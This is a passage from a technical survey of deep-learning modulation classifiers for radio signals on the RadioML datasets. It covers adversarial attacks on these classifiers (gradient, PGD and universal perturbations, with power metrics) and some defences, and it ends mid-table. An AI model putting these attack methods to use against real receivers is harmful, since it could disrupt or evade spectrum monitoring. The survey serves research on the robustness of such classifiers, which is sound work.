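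Some inputs lose essential information. Rajendran and colleagues also tried the magnitude of the window's spectrum, which shows how much power lies at each frequency and discards phase. Accuracy on the eleven modulations was only 19%, even at high SNR. QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM have the same average spectrum if they use the same symbol rate and pulse filter, so a network with only this input has little information to tell them apart.

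They split the windows from −10 dB upwards into equal halves for training and testing, and left out weaker signals because training converged slowly on them. The LSTM averaged about 90% accuracy from 0 dB up. A single-layer version did 6 points worse at high SNR, and neither adding a third layer nor doubling the cells to 256 helped. Zhang and colleagues compared fourteen networks on a 60/20/20 split for training, validation and testing. The LSTM had the highest peak accuracy on 2016.10b (94% at 18 dB) and on 2018.01A (98.39% at 22 dB).

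### Hybrids of convolution and recurrence

Many designs put convolutional layers before recurrent ones because convolution picks out short patterns efficiently and recurrence relates them over time. CLDNN, an early example, has three convolutional layers and one LSTM layer. The LSTM receives the outputs of both the first and third convolutional layers, which give it both raw and processed features. CLDNN has 164,433 parameters for 128-sample windows.

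MCLDNN, the usual reference among hybrids, starts with three parallel convolutional paths that take I alone, Q alone, and both together. The network merges their outputs and feeds them to two LSTM layers. It has 406,199 parameters and the highest peak accuracy of the fourteen networks on RadioML 2016.10a, 92.05% at 10 dB.

A small part of PET-CGDNN estimates the carrier phase offset from the window and rotates the samples to undo it, as a conventional receiver would. Convolutional layers and a GRU then classify the corrected signal. The model has 71,871 parameters, the fewest of the fourteen, and is within about 2 points of MCLDNN on average in the runs listed in *HFEMCNet*.

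HFEMCNet, one of two 2026 designs that continue in this direction, adds the magnitude spectra of I and Q to the three paths of MCLDNN. The spectra supplement the samples, though they are nearly useless alone. After convolution, two LSTM layers process a sequence of 248 steps with 100 features per step.

The other, TDRNN, comes from *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks*. It has a denoising step after its first convolutional layer, in which a small subnetwork calculates a threshold τ from the average magnitude of that layer's outputs. The step sets every value between −τ and τ to zero and moves all others towards zero by τ, on the assumption that small values are mostly noise. Two more convolutional layers and a 64-unit GRU follow, for a total of 41,821 parameters. The denoising step raised the network's average accuracy on 2016.10a from 54.8%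 to 63.5%.

### Transformers

A transformer works on tokens, which are lists of numbers that each describe a piece of the input. For radio signals, convolutional layers usually make the tokens. *Comparative Analysis of Attention Mechanisms for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Catak, Kuzlu and Cali, 2025) uses two such layers. The first slides 32 filters of length seven along the window, and the second slides 64 filters of length five over the first layer's output, moving two positions at a time. This produces about 64 tokens of 64 numbers each. Each token depends on 11 consecutive samples, a little more than one symbol at 8 samples per symbol.

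The network then compares the tokens by a procedure called attention. It multiplies each token by three learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. The relevance of token j to token i is the product of i's query and j's key, and softmax turns the relevances into weights that add up to 1:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query, which is 16 in this network. The new version of token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. An LSTM has to carry information step by step from the first symbol to the last, but attention relates the two in one operation. This requires a comparison for every pair of tokens, about 4,000 for 64 tokens, and the number grows with the square of the window length.

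Catak and colleagues run four such comparisons in parallel, each with its own matrices, and follow them with a small dense network. After two of these layers, the classifier averages the tokens and classifies the result. It has about 110,000 parameters.

They also tested two restricted kinds of attention. In one, a token could draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and in the other, only on tokens up to four positions away. Accuracy fell from 85.05% to 83.93% and 83.64% respectively, with the loss concentrated in the QAM classes. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.74 and 0.73 for 16QAM, and from 0.81 to about 0.75 and 0.72 for 64QAM. Frequency-shift schemes and PAM4 did as well or slightly better with local attention. This makes sense, because a frequency shift is visible within a symbol or two, whereas telling a coarse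 grid of points from a fine one takes many symbols.

The transformer's 85.05% covers only signals from −6 to 18 dB, so it is not directly comparable with the roughly 60% that other networks reach over a wider range. Over the same −6 to 18 dB, the accuracies listed in *HFEMCNet* average 84.0% for the LSTM, 85.5% for MCLDNN and 87.2% for HFEMCNet. The comparison is rough because those networks were trained on the full range of SNRs, but it puts the transformer level with recurrent designs.

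MCformer, from 2021, was one of the first transformers for modulation classification. It combines convolutional and attention layers. According to Catak and colleagues, it achieves satisfactory accuracy at all SNRs on RadioML 2016.10b with far fewer parameters than earlier networks. In 2022, other researchers built a transformer encoder of about 265,000 parameters for weak signals, and they later built MobileRaT, a compact version for drones. MoE-AMC sends weak signals to a transformer and strong ones to a ResNet.

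Adding attention to a good convolutional network has not reliably improved accuracy. When Harper and colleagues added it to theirs, average accuracy on 2018.01A fell from 62.9% to 62.3%, although the network grew from 174,000 to 221,088 parameters. They suggest that the extra parameters made training harder.

### Why the averages are near 60%

Papers on RadioML usually report accuracy averaged over all labelled SNRs. Each SNR has the same number of windows, so SNRs where classification is nearly impossible count as much as the easy ones. The table gives accuracy on 2016.10a in percent, calculated from the per-SNR figures in *HFEMCNet*, which uses a 60/20/20 split.

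| Network | −20 to −2 dB | 0 to 18 dB | All SNRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 convolutional network, rebuilt | 31.4 | 80.6 | 56.0 |
| LSTM | 30.9 | 90.1 | 60.5 |
| PET-CGDNN | 31.7 | 89.1 | 60.4 |
| MCLDNN | 32.5 | 91.1 | 61.8 |
| HFEMCNet | 32.6 | 92.7 | 62.6 |

At −20 dB every network scores between 9% and 10%, close to the 9.1% expected from guessing. The best reaches only about 25% at −10 dB. Accuracy climbs steeply between −8 and 0 dB, then levels off. A network that made no errors at 0 dB and above but only matched MCLDNN below that would average just 66%.

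Average accuracy on 2018.01A is similar, but for a different reason. The LSTM averages 17% over the ten levels below 0 dB, where guessing succeeds even less often because there are 24 classes. It reaches 59% at 0 dB and 92% at 6 dB. It scores about 98% at each of the eleven levels from 10 dB to 30 dB, which raises its overall average to 63.7%. With only levels up to 18 dB, as in the 2016 files, the average would be about 53%.

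The plateau is higher on 2018.01A, even though the dataset has more modulations, mainly because its windows are eight times as long. O'Shea and colleagues found that each doubling of the window added about 3 points, with little further gain beyond 512 or 1,024 samples. Harper and colleagues shortened the 2018.01A windows without retraining their network. Its peak accuracy began to drop at 256 samples and dropped more clearly at 128, the window length of the 2016 files.

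The older convolutional design does not benefit from the longer window. Its accuracy on 2018.01A stays at about 68% even at 30 dB, and it has 13 million parameters, while the LSTM reaches 98% with about 203,000.

### Which modulations the networks confuse

The errors that remain at high SNR are concentrated in a few groups of modulations, and these groups are much the same for every kind of network.

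On the 2016 RadioML releases, all fourteen networks that Zhang and colleagues tested label many wideband FM windows as double-sideband AM. Both classes carry a podcast, and during its pauses both transmitters send a bare carrier, so those windows contain nothing that distinguishes the two. The transformer of Catak and colleagues has an F1 score of about 0.50 for wideband FM and 0.74 for double-sideband AM. Each class makes up an eleventh of the data, so mislabelling half of the wideband FM windows lowers overall accuracy by 4.5 points. This confusion accounts for much of the gap between the accuracy plateau of 91% to 93% and a perfect score, and a better network cannot remove it because it comes from the data.

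The other pair that classifiers persistently confuse on these releases is 16QAM and 64QAM. The confusion probably comes from the short window, from which the network has to judge the spacing of the points without knowing the phase, timing or echoes. At equal power, neighbouring 64QAM points are only about half as far apart as those of 16QAM. Rajendran and colleagues instead attribute the confusion to 16QAM being a subset of 64QAM, because the inner sixteen points of the larger grid form the smaller one. That can hardly be the cause, since the chance that 16 random 64QAM symbols all fall on the inner points is about one in four billion. Zhang and colleagues saw slightly less confusion on 2016.10b, which has six times as many training windows per class.

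O'Shea and colleagues offered a similar explanation in 2016 for 8PSK windows that their network labelled as QPSK at 18 dB. If every symbol in a window falls on four evenly spaced phases of the eight, the signal is identical to QPSK. This happens to only 0.8% of 8PSK signals with 8 symbols in the window, and to about one in 33,000 with 16 symbols. Any higher rate of confusion must have another cause, such as fading.

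On 2018.01A the confusions lie within families:

- 16PSK with 32PSK
- 64QAM, 128QAM and 256QAM with one another
- 64APSK with 128APSK
- 4ASK with 8ASK, which have four and eight amplitude levels
- AM with a carrier and AM with the carrier suppressed

Harper and colleagues found that their best network separated the QAM variants better than the ResNet did, though these variants remained a main source of error.

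The PSK confusion is smaller than the labelled SNR should allow. At 10 dB by the 2017 study's definition of SNR, noise scatters the phase of each symbol by about 13 degrees. Neighbouring points are 22.5 degrees apart in 16PSK and 11.25 degrees apart in 32PSK, so both would blur into a uniform ring, and even a likelihood test could not separate them within 1,024 samples. A classifier that had to guess between the two could score at most 95.8% overall, yet the LSTM scores 97.8% on signals labelled 10 dB. The signals in the public file are probably several decibels stronger than the definition implies.

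### How much newer designs add

The largest single improvement on 2016.10a was from the 2016 convolutional network to the 2017 LSTM, which added 4.5 points to the average and nearly 10 points at 0 dB and above. HFEMCNet, nine years after the LSTM, improves on it by 2.1 points on the average and 2.5 points at 0 dB and above.

Differences this small are hard to interpret. A test set of 44,000 windows, a fifth of 2016.10a, gives a sampling error of about a quarter of a point on an average accuracy near 60%, and differences in training add more variation. MCLDNN averages 60.5% on 2016.10a in *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks*, 61.8% in *HFEMCNet* and 62.1% in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. That 1.6-point spread for one network is twice the lead over MCLDNN that *HFEMCNet* reports. Harper and colleagues attribute similar discrepancies to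 the lack of a common split of 2018.01A, and they published the split they used.

Classifiers have made no clear progress on 2018.01A since the LSTM. The LSTM's 63.7% average in the *HFEMCNet* runs equals that of Harper and colleagues' best convolutional network, although the LSTM trained on about 1.5 million windows and the convolutional network on one million.

Newer designs have made clearer progress in size and speed. TDRNN scored 63.5% on 2016.10a, 3 points more than MCLDNN in the same experiments, with a tenth of the parameters. It classified a window in 0.007 milliseconds, compared with 0.16 for MCLDNN. On half of 2018.01A, it scored 60.6% to MCLDNN's 61.7% but was more than twice as fast.

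The decision trees of Yu and colleagues, which have about 178,000 parameters, have the highest average accuracy on 2016.10a in these comparisons, at 66.1%. Their method first estimates which of five SNR bands a signal falls in, then blends the outputs of classifiers trained for each band. It averages 43.4% below 0 dB, compared with 33.3% for MCLDNN, but from 0 dB up it averages 88.8%, compared with 91.1% for MCLDNN. A receiver that works mainly with strong signals would do better with MCLDNN, even though MCLDNN's overall average is 4 points lower.

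## Adversarial attacks on RadioML classifiers and how their strength is measured

The networks in the previous section correctly classify roughly 80% to 93% of the signals in RadioML 2016.10a that are labelled with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB or more. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, showed that a weak, carefully computed signal can reduce that accuracy to zero. They chose 2016.10a because the data and the code for its network were public. Their repository, *Security and Robustness of Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems*, contains the attack as step-by-step notebooks. Most of the attacks on modulation classifiers listed in the review *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (2020) use the same dataset.

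### The smallest perturbation that changes the label

Let x stand for a window, which in 2016.10a is a list of 256 numbers, and let ℓ(x) be the label that the classifier gives it. Sadeghi and Larsson define the adversarial perturbation r for that window as the solution of

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to ℓ(x + r) ≠ ℓ(x)

with the further condition that x + r is still a valid input. The l2 norm, ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squares of r's 256 numbers. Each window is a point in a space of 256 dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into 11 regions, one for each modulation. The adversarial perturbation is the shortest step from x into another region.

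The l2 norm suits radio because it measures power, which the attacker's transmitter has to supply. The power of one sample is I² + Q², so the average power of a perturbation r over N samples is ‖r‖₂²/N. Some researchers instead use the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single I or Q value. It limits the perturbation's peaks but does not determine its total power unless every value changes by the full amount.

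Robust accuracy at a given attack power is the fraction of windows that the classifier labels correctly and whose smallest perturbation that changes the label needs more than that power. It equals the clean accuracy at zero power and falls as power increases. No practical method is certain to find the smallest perturbation for a neural network, so a published curve is an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

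### How a gradient gives the direction

Training minimises a number called the loss, L, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker wants to raise it. For a small perturbation,

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + r·∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input numbers. Among all perturbations with the same l2 norm, the product r·∇L is largest when r points along the gradient. This is the fast gradient method. If the limit is on the l∞ norm, the best choice is to change every number by the full allowance ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This version is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

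Both methods take one step of fixed length, which may be longer than necessary or too short to change the label. Sadeghi and Larsson refined the fast gradient method as follows:

1. For each modulation, compute the gradient that makes this label more likely.
2. Find the shortest step in that direction that changes the classifier's answer. The algorithm tries half the maximum length, then a shorter step if the answer has changed or a longer one if it has not, and continues halving the interval.
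3. Keep the modulation that needed the shortest step.

This search covers only eleven straight lines from x, so it may miss the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also pulls the result back inside the allowed norm after every step. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still defines an attack by the smallest l2 norm, but it tests with seven methods, including PGD and AutoAttack, a package of four complementary attacks.

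### Perturbation-to-signal and perturbation-to-noise ratios

A norm is hard to interpret on its own, so Sadeghi and Larsson introduced two ratios. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the perturbation's power Pᵣ divided by the signal's power Pₛ. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is Pᵣ divided by the noise power Pₙ. Since the SNR is Pₛ/Pₙ,

PNR = Pᵣ/Pₙ = (Pᵣ/Pₛ) × (Pₛ/Pₙ) = PSR × SNR

Decibels turn products into sums, so PNR = PSR + SNR when all three are in decibels.

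If a signal has power 1 and an SNR of 10 dB, the noise power is 0.1. A perturbation with a PSR of −20 dB then has power 0.01, a hundredth of the signal power and a tenth of the noise power. Its PNR is therefore −10 dB, which is the sum of the PSR and the SNR (−20 + 10).

A perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −20 dB gives a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of −20 dB when the SNR is 0 dB, and −2 dB when the SNR is 18 dB. The PSR measures the perturbation's power relative to the signal, while the PNR indicates how well the noise hides the perturbation.

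Both the SNR and the PNR here are measured against the noise power across the whole sampled band. Since most digital signals in 2016.10a fill only about 17% of that band, a perturbation at a PNR of 0 dB that stays entirely within the signal's band is almost 8 dB stronger than the noise there.

A stored window contains signal and noise already mixed, so an attacker who wants a given PNR has to work from the window's total power, Pₛ + Pₙ = Pₙ(SNR + 1). Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, use the resulting formula:

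‖r‖₂ = √(PNR × ‖x‖₂² / (SNR + 1))

with the ratios as plain numbers. For a window of unit energy at 10 dB, a PNR of −10 dB gives √(0.1/11), or a norm of 0.095. The formula depends on the dataset's SNR labels, some of which are wrong.

Some researchers measure strength by inverting the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR). In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) divide the signal's energy by the perturbation's, so their 10 dB is a PSR of −10 dB. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) use the same inverted ratio in *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* and argue for a relative measure because I/Q signals differ greatly in power. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) uses a PSR of −20 dB.

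Liu and colleagues instead give the l∞ limit ε, from 0.1 to 0.2, for most of their attacks. This limit shows how strong a perturbation is relative to the signal only if the scale of the window is known. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.1 has power 2ε² = 0.02, which is 17 dB below a window of average power 1 but only 7 dB below a window of average power 0.1. For two other attacks they give the number of steps, from 1 to 9, which measures effort rather than power.

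### The attack on VT-CNN2

Sadeghi and Larsson attacked VT-CNN2, the wider version of the 2016 convolutional network. They trained it on half of 2016.10a, kept the other half for testing, and plotted its accuracy against the perturbation-to-noise ratio at three SNR levels. When the perturbation had about the same power as the noise, the network misclassified every window at all three levels. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise power or less still reduced accuracy considerably. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation as strong as the noise has a tenth of the signal's power.

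Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same network and dataset to test a defence. They attacked 1,000 test windows at 10 dB and averaged the results for each modulation over ten separately trained networks. The table gives the undefended network's accuracy in percent. It leaves out 16QAM and wideband FM because the researchers reported only modulations that the network classified correctly more than 40% of the time without an attack.

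| Modulation | PNR −10 dB (PSR −20 dB) | PNR 0 dB (PSR −10 dB) |
|---|---|---|
| PAM4 | 86.3 | 37.0 |
| GFSK | 74.5 | 1.3 |
| CPFSK | 65.7 | 1.6 |
| BPSK | 64.4 | 0.2 |
| Double-sideband AM | 61.0 | 21.0 |
| Single-sideband AM | 16.5 | 0.1 |
| 64QAM | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| QPSK | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| 8PSK | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The nine modulations average 43% at the lower power and 7% at the higher. This confirms most of the 2018 result, but more than a third of the PAM4 windows were still classified correctly under a perturbation as strong as the noise. Differences in training may explain the gap. The averages also hide large differences between the modulations in the table. At a PSR of −20 dB, an attacker who transmits QPSK is almost certain to have the signal misclassified, while one who transmits PAM4 gains little.

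### One perturbation for every signal

Sadeghi and Larsson noted that this first attack relied on the limiting assumptions that the attacker knows the exact input, is synchronised with the transmitter, and knows the network completely. They then removed each assumption.

To remove the first, they looked for a universal perturbation, a single waveform that fools the classifier whatever signal it is added to. Their method computes the gradient of the loss for each window in a small random set, 50 in the runs they timed. It scales each gradient to length 1 and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. It then takes the first principal component, the direction v that maximizes the sum of (nᵢ·v)², where nᵢ is the scaled gradient of window i. If many windows are vulnerable in similar directions, v is close to those directions. The perturbation is v multiplied by the allowed norm.

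At a PSR of −10 dB, this single waveform halved the network's accuracy. Computing it took 0.3 seconds. An earlier method from image recognition, which computes a new perturbation for each window, took 20 to 30 seconds and fooled the network on fewer windows.

To address the other two assumptions, Sadeghi and Larsson computed a universal perturbation on a substitute network that was fully connected, with no convolutional layers, and applied it to VT-CNN2. They also shifted the perturbation by a random number of samples, wrapping the end around to the start, to match what a receiver would record if the attacker repeated the 128-sample waveform continuously and the window began at an arbitrary moment. The shifted perturbation from the substitute was almost as harmful as the synchronised one computed on VT-CNN2 itself. However, the substitute was trained on the same dataset as VT-CNN2, so the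 attacker still knew a great deal.

The universal perturbation has become a standard test. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) includes the principal-component method among its attacks. In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) computed ten universal perturbations, each from 50 random windows at 10 dB, and applied them to 5,490 test windows. Their defence, which rejects windows it cannot classify confidently, was almost 20 percentage points more accurate than undefended VT-CNN2 at a PNR of 0 dB.

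### Comparison with random noise

Any added signal does some harm to classification, so an attack is interesting only if it does more harm than noise of the same power. Sadeghi and Larsson compared their universal perturbations with Gaussian noise of the same power from a simulated jammer, and the noise did far less harm.

Flowers and colleagues trained a VT-CNN2-type network with seven-sample filters on 2016.10a, then used FGSM to attack signals they generated without channel noise. A perturbation 10 dB weaker than the signal pushed accuracy below random guessing. Gaussian noise had to be 8 dB stronger than the perturbation to do the same.

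Maroto and colleagues found a much larger gap when they used FGSM at a PSR of −20 dB to attack the cleanest windows in 2016.10a, at 18 dB. Noise needed about 28 dB more power to cause a similar loss, which would make it stronger than the signal. The two results are for different amounts of damage. FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting point, which predicts the change in loss well only for small steps, so its advantage over noise is probably greatest for weak perturbations. For the simplified weighted-sum classifier described earlier, the advantage was 24 dB.

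Maroto and colleagues also ran 20-step PGD against the same type of network on both main RadioML datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | No attack | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016.10a | 58.6 | 44.4 | 32.5 | 16.8 |
| 2018.01A | 45.2 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

Accuracy falls much faster on 2018.01A, where a perturbation with about 3% of the signal's power makes the network less accurate than random guessing. The dataset's larger set of similar modulations and its longer windows may both contribute. Flowers and colleagues tested window length separately by training three copies of one network on windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples, using their own simulated signals with five modulations. The longest window gave the best accuracy without an attack and the worst once the perturbation was within 15 dB of the signal. They attribute this to more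 perturbation energy entering the classifier when the window is longer.

Two other replications from 2019 support the basic finding but measure its size less precisely. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* uses the Carlini and Wagner attack, which minimises the perturbation's l2 norm plus a penalty that vanishes once the classifier outputs a wrong label. The paper computes perturbations for a network with four dense hidden layers, using the eight digital modulations of 2016.10a, and applies them to eight other kinds of classifier, including a support vector machine, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method. All nine lost accuracy, so the perturbations transferred even to classifiers that are not neural networks. The paper reports accuracy at each SNR but not perturbation power, so its results cannot be compared with those above.

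In *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019) used four modulations from 2018.01A at 14 dB and above, which their network classified almost perfectly. FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowered the network's accuracy by 30% to 40% on average.

### What the set-up assumes

In nearly all these experiments, the attacker adds the perturbation to the signal as an array of numbers in a computer's memory. Flowers and colleagues call this "direct access", because an attacker could do the same to a real receiver only from inside its signal-processing chain. They consider such tests useful for finding a classifier's worst case but less realistic for radio. The table lists the assumptions behind Sadeghi and Larsson's two attacks.

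| Assumption | Attack on each window | Shifted universal attack from the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows every sample of the input, including the noise | Yes | No |
| The attacker knows where the window begins | Yes | No |
| The attacker knows the network's weights | Yes | No |
| The attacker has the training data | Yes | Yes |
| The perturbation reaches the classifier unchanged, with no channel in between | Yes | Yes |
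| The samples keep their full digital precision | Yes | Yes |

The first assumption is strong because most of the noise in a received signal arises inside the receiver, after the perturbation has arrived, so no transmitter can know it in advance. Maroto and colleagues therefore added fresh noise, 20 dB below the signal, after computing their perturbations. This raised accuracy only slightly, from 32.5% to 33.1% on 2016.10a at a PSR of −20 dB.

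Flowers and colleagues found that stronger noise weakened the attack for three of the four modulations they tested. In one BPSK example, noise with half the perturbation's power was enough to restore the correct label on average. Maroto and colleagues used a 20-step attack and Flowers and colleagues used a one-step attack, which may also have affected the results.

Knowing the window's boundaries matters more for FGSM. When Flowers and colleagues shifted the window by four samples (half a symbol) at a PSR of −12 dB, the classifier's accuracy rose by 20%. Shifts of more than one symbol did not weaken the attack further.

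Flowers and colleagues also simulated a frequency offset between transmitter and receiver. An offset of 0.1% of the sample rate raised accuracy under attack by about 10%. Over 128 samples, such an offset rotates the constellation by 46 degrees, so by the end of the window the perturbation is no longer in the direction the attacker intended. A real channel also delays, fades and filters the perturbation. Kim (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, simulated fading and path loss between the attacker and the receiver and found the classifier still vulnerable, though transmission between real radios is a harder test than simulation.

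Digital precision is a problem only for very weak perturbations. RadioML stores each number in four bytes, while a receiver's converter rounds each measurement to one of a limited number of levels. If a signal fills an 8-bit converter, its amplitude spans 127 steps. A perturbation at a PSR of −20 dB then has an amplitude of about 13 steps and remains after rounding, but at −55 dB its amplitude is only about a quarter of a step. Flowers and colleagues saw their 256-sample network overtake the 512-sample one at −55 dB, so a real receiver might not reproduce that part of their result.

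### What "imperceptible" means for a radio signal

The term "imperceptible perturbation" comes from image recognition, where it means a change that a person looking at the picture does not notice. In the best-known example, a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon after a change of 0.007 to the colour values. Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* that this is the size of the smallest step in 8-bit colour. Flowers and colleagues needed an ε of about 0.079 to push their radio classifier below random guessing. The two figures are not directly comparable, partly because the image has almost 200,000 numbers to change and the radio window has only 256.

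Nobody looks at the I/Q samples that a classifier receives, so radio researchers need a criterion for imperceptibility other than human vision. Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation imperceptible, or nearly so, if its PNR is 0 dB or less, meaning that it is no stronger than the noise at the receiver. But an algorithm can detect patterns that power alone does not reveal. Flowers and colleagues show a BPSK signal that carries all its information in the I samples, and the FGSM perturbation is plainly visible in the Q samples as a series of rectangular steps. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller could tell attacked signals from clean ones by comparing the peak-to-average power ratio across many windows, although the test needed more data for 16QAM.

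Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller propose a different definition of imperceptibility for communication signals. They call a perturbation imperceptible if a receiver can remove it by filtering and error correction, so that the bit-error rate (the share of message bits received wrongly) stays close to that of the clean signal. This definition suits a transmitter that is hiding its modulation from an eavesdropper.

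The two definitions can give different results. Flowers and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy on BPSK to about zero with a perturbation only 4 dB weaker than the signal, or 40% of its power. At SNRs above 15 dB, this perturbation was far stronger than the noise and would fail the PNR test. But it had no noticeable effect on the bit-error rate, since the two BPSK points are far apart, so the recipient could still read the message. With 16QAM, a perturbation of the same relative power corrupted about 16% of the bits even without any noise.

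At lower SNRs, the transmitter needs more power to hide its modulation from the classifier without raising the bit-error rate. To hide BPSK with a perturbation 8 dB below the signal and keep the bit-error rate that an unperturbed signal has at 10 dB, it needs about 2 dB more power. QPSK needs about 4 dB more to bring the classifier's accuracy below 20%.

Image researchers also require that a perturbation leave the true label unchanged, which they can judge only by eye. For modulation, a likelihood test can check this mathematically by finding which constellation the symbols fit best. Maroto and colleagues trained a network on 16 digital modulations with only Gaussian noise added, then computed perturbations meant to make the network classify a signal as BPSK. To deceive an ideal classifier, such a perturbation would have to move each symbol towards a BPSK point, but on a QPSK signal most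 symbols did not move that way. The network had evidently learned to use something other than the positions of the constellation points, and an eavesdropper using a likelihood test might not have been fooled.

RadioML cannot be used to measure bit-error rate because its files don't record the transmitted bits. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that this is partly why most studies report only power ratios. The researchers generated their own signals with known messages and found that adversarial perturbations caused slightly more decoding errors than random noise of comparable power, especially at high SNR.

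## How the three kinds of network compare under attack

No kind of network is consistently harder to fool than the others on RadioML data. Published comparisons find sometimes large differences, but the ranking changes with the set of modulations, the training and the attack. Several defended networks also look more robust than they probably are, because researchers tested them with weak attacks.

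### Curves and single points

Robust accuracy, the share of windows still classified correctly under attack, starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the perturbation's power grows. It must eventually fall almost to zero, because at a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of 3 dB the attacker has enough power to cancel the signal and replace it with one of a different modulation.

Two networks' accuracy curves may cross, so comparing them at a single attack strength can be misleading. In *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) trained VT-CNN2, the widened 2016 convolutional network, and a ResNet on deliberately perturbed windows from RadioML 2018.01A. Without an attack, VT-CNN2 scored 37.2% and the ResNet 36.1%. At a PSR of −15 dB, VT-CNN2 scored 13.7% and the ResNet 28.6%.

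Accuracy averaged over all signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) is low even without an attack, so many researchers attack only windows at 10 dB. Their curves then apply only to signals at that SNR.

Finally, papers do not all compute the power axis the same way. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification* (Yang and Sahay, 2025) obtains the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) by adding the SNR to the ratio of perturbation power to received power, both in decibels. But the received power already includes noise, so this method understates the PNR by 0.4 dB at an SNR of 10 dB, 3 dB at 0 dB and 10.4 dB at −10 dB.

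### Transformers

In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) compared two transformers on RadioML 2016.10a, a large one with four attention layers and 801,675 parameters and a compact one with two layers and 230,699 parameters. They trained both adversarially, mixing freshly perturbed windows into every batch, and then attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD) on 1,000 test windows at an SNR of 10 dB. The table gives accuracy in percent.

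| Transformer | PNR −30 dB (PSR −40 dB) | PNR −20 dB (PSR −30 dB) | PNR −10 dB (PSR −20 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 86.3 | 82.2 | 63.1 |
| Compact | 78.8 | 74.5 | 50.8 |

A perturbation at a PSR of −40 dB has a ten-thousandth of the signal's power, so the accuracies in the first column are probably close to the clean ones. The large network's lead grows from 7.5 to 12.3 points as the attack gets stronger.

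Training had a larger effect than network size. Zhang and colleagues also trained a compact transformer by distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. The compact transformer was trained to classify perturbed windows correctly and to match the large network's attention weights on them. At a PNR of −10 dB, it scored 71.7% against the one-step fast gradient method and about 63% against PGD, level with the large network. A transformer with ordinary training scored about 55% and 37%. Training alone therefore changed the PGD result by about 26 points, twice the gap between the two sizes.

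*Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, adds an attack detector to the large transformer. An extra token passes through the attention layers with the pieces of the signal, and a small dense network then uses it to label the window clean or attacked. Detection accounts for nine-tenths of the weight in the training loss.

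The test again used 2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, with 1,000 clean windows and 1,000 attacked ones. An attacked window counted as correct if the network either identified the modulation or raised the alarm. At a PNR of 0 dB, 32% of the PGD windows got past the new design. Almost all of the PGD windows got past the four comparison systems: a transformer with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, the distilled compact transformer, and a rejection system built on a convolutional network. At a PNR of −10 dB, the new design was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the adversarially trained and distilled transformers, and 26 points more accurate than the rejection system.

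Most of that gain comes from the alarm. The network flagged 80% of PGD windows at a PNR of −10 dB and 68% at 0 dB. An eavesdropper who receives an alarm knows that someone is interfering but not which modulation is in use, so the attack still succeeds if its only aim is to hide the modulation. The accuracy figure also pools clean and attacked windows. An operator would need separate results for each, because a network that flagged every window would be perfect on the attacked half of the test and useless on the clean half.

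These experiments allow a rough comparison with VT-CNN2. Under the fast gradient method at the same SNR and PNR, VT-CNN2 averages 43% accuracy over nine modulations, compared with 55% for the undefended transformer. The transformer probably had higher clean accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects resistance to the attack.

### Convolutional, recurrent and hybrid networks

Maroto and colleagues compared their two convolutional networks on 2018.01A over its full SNR range, −20 to 30 dB. They attacked with 20 steps of PGD and limited each perturbation relative to the signal's power. The table gives accuracy in percent. The second column gives the strength of any perturbations used in training.

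| Network | Training PSR | No attack | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 | none | 45.2 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| VT-CNN2 | −20 dB | 37.2 | 29.2 | 25.1 | 13.7 |
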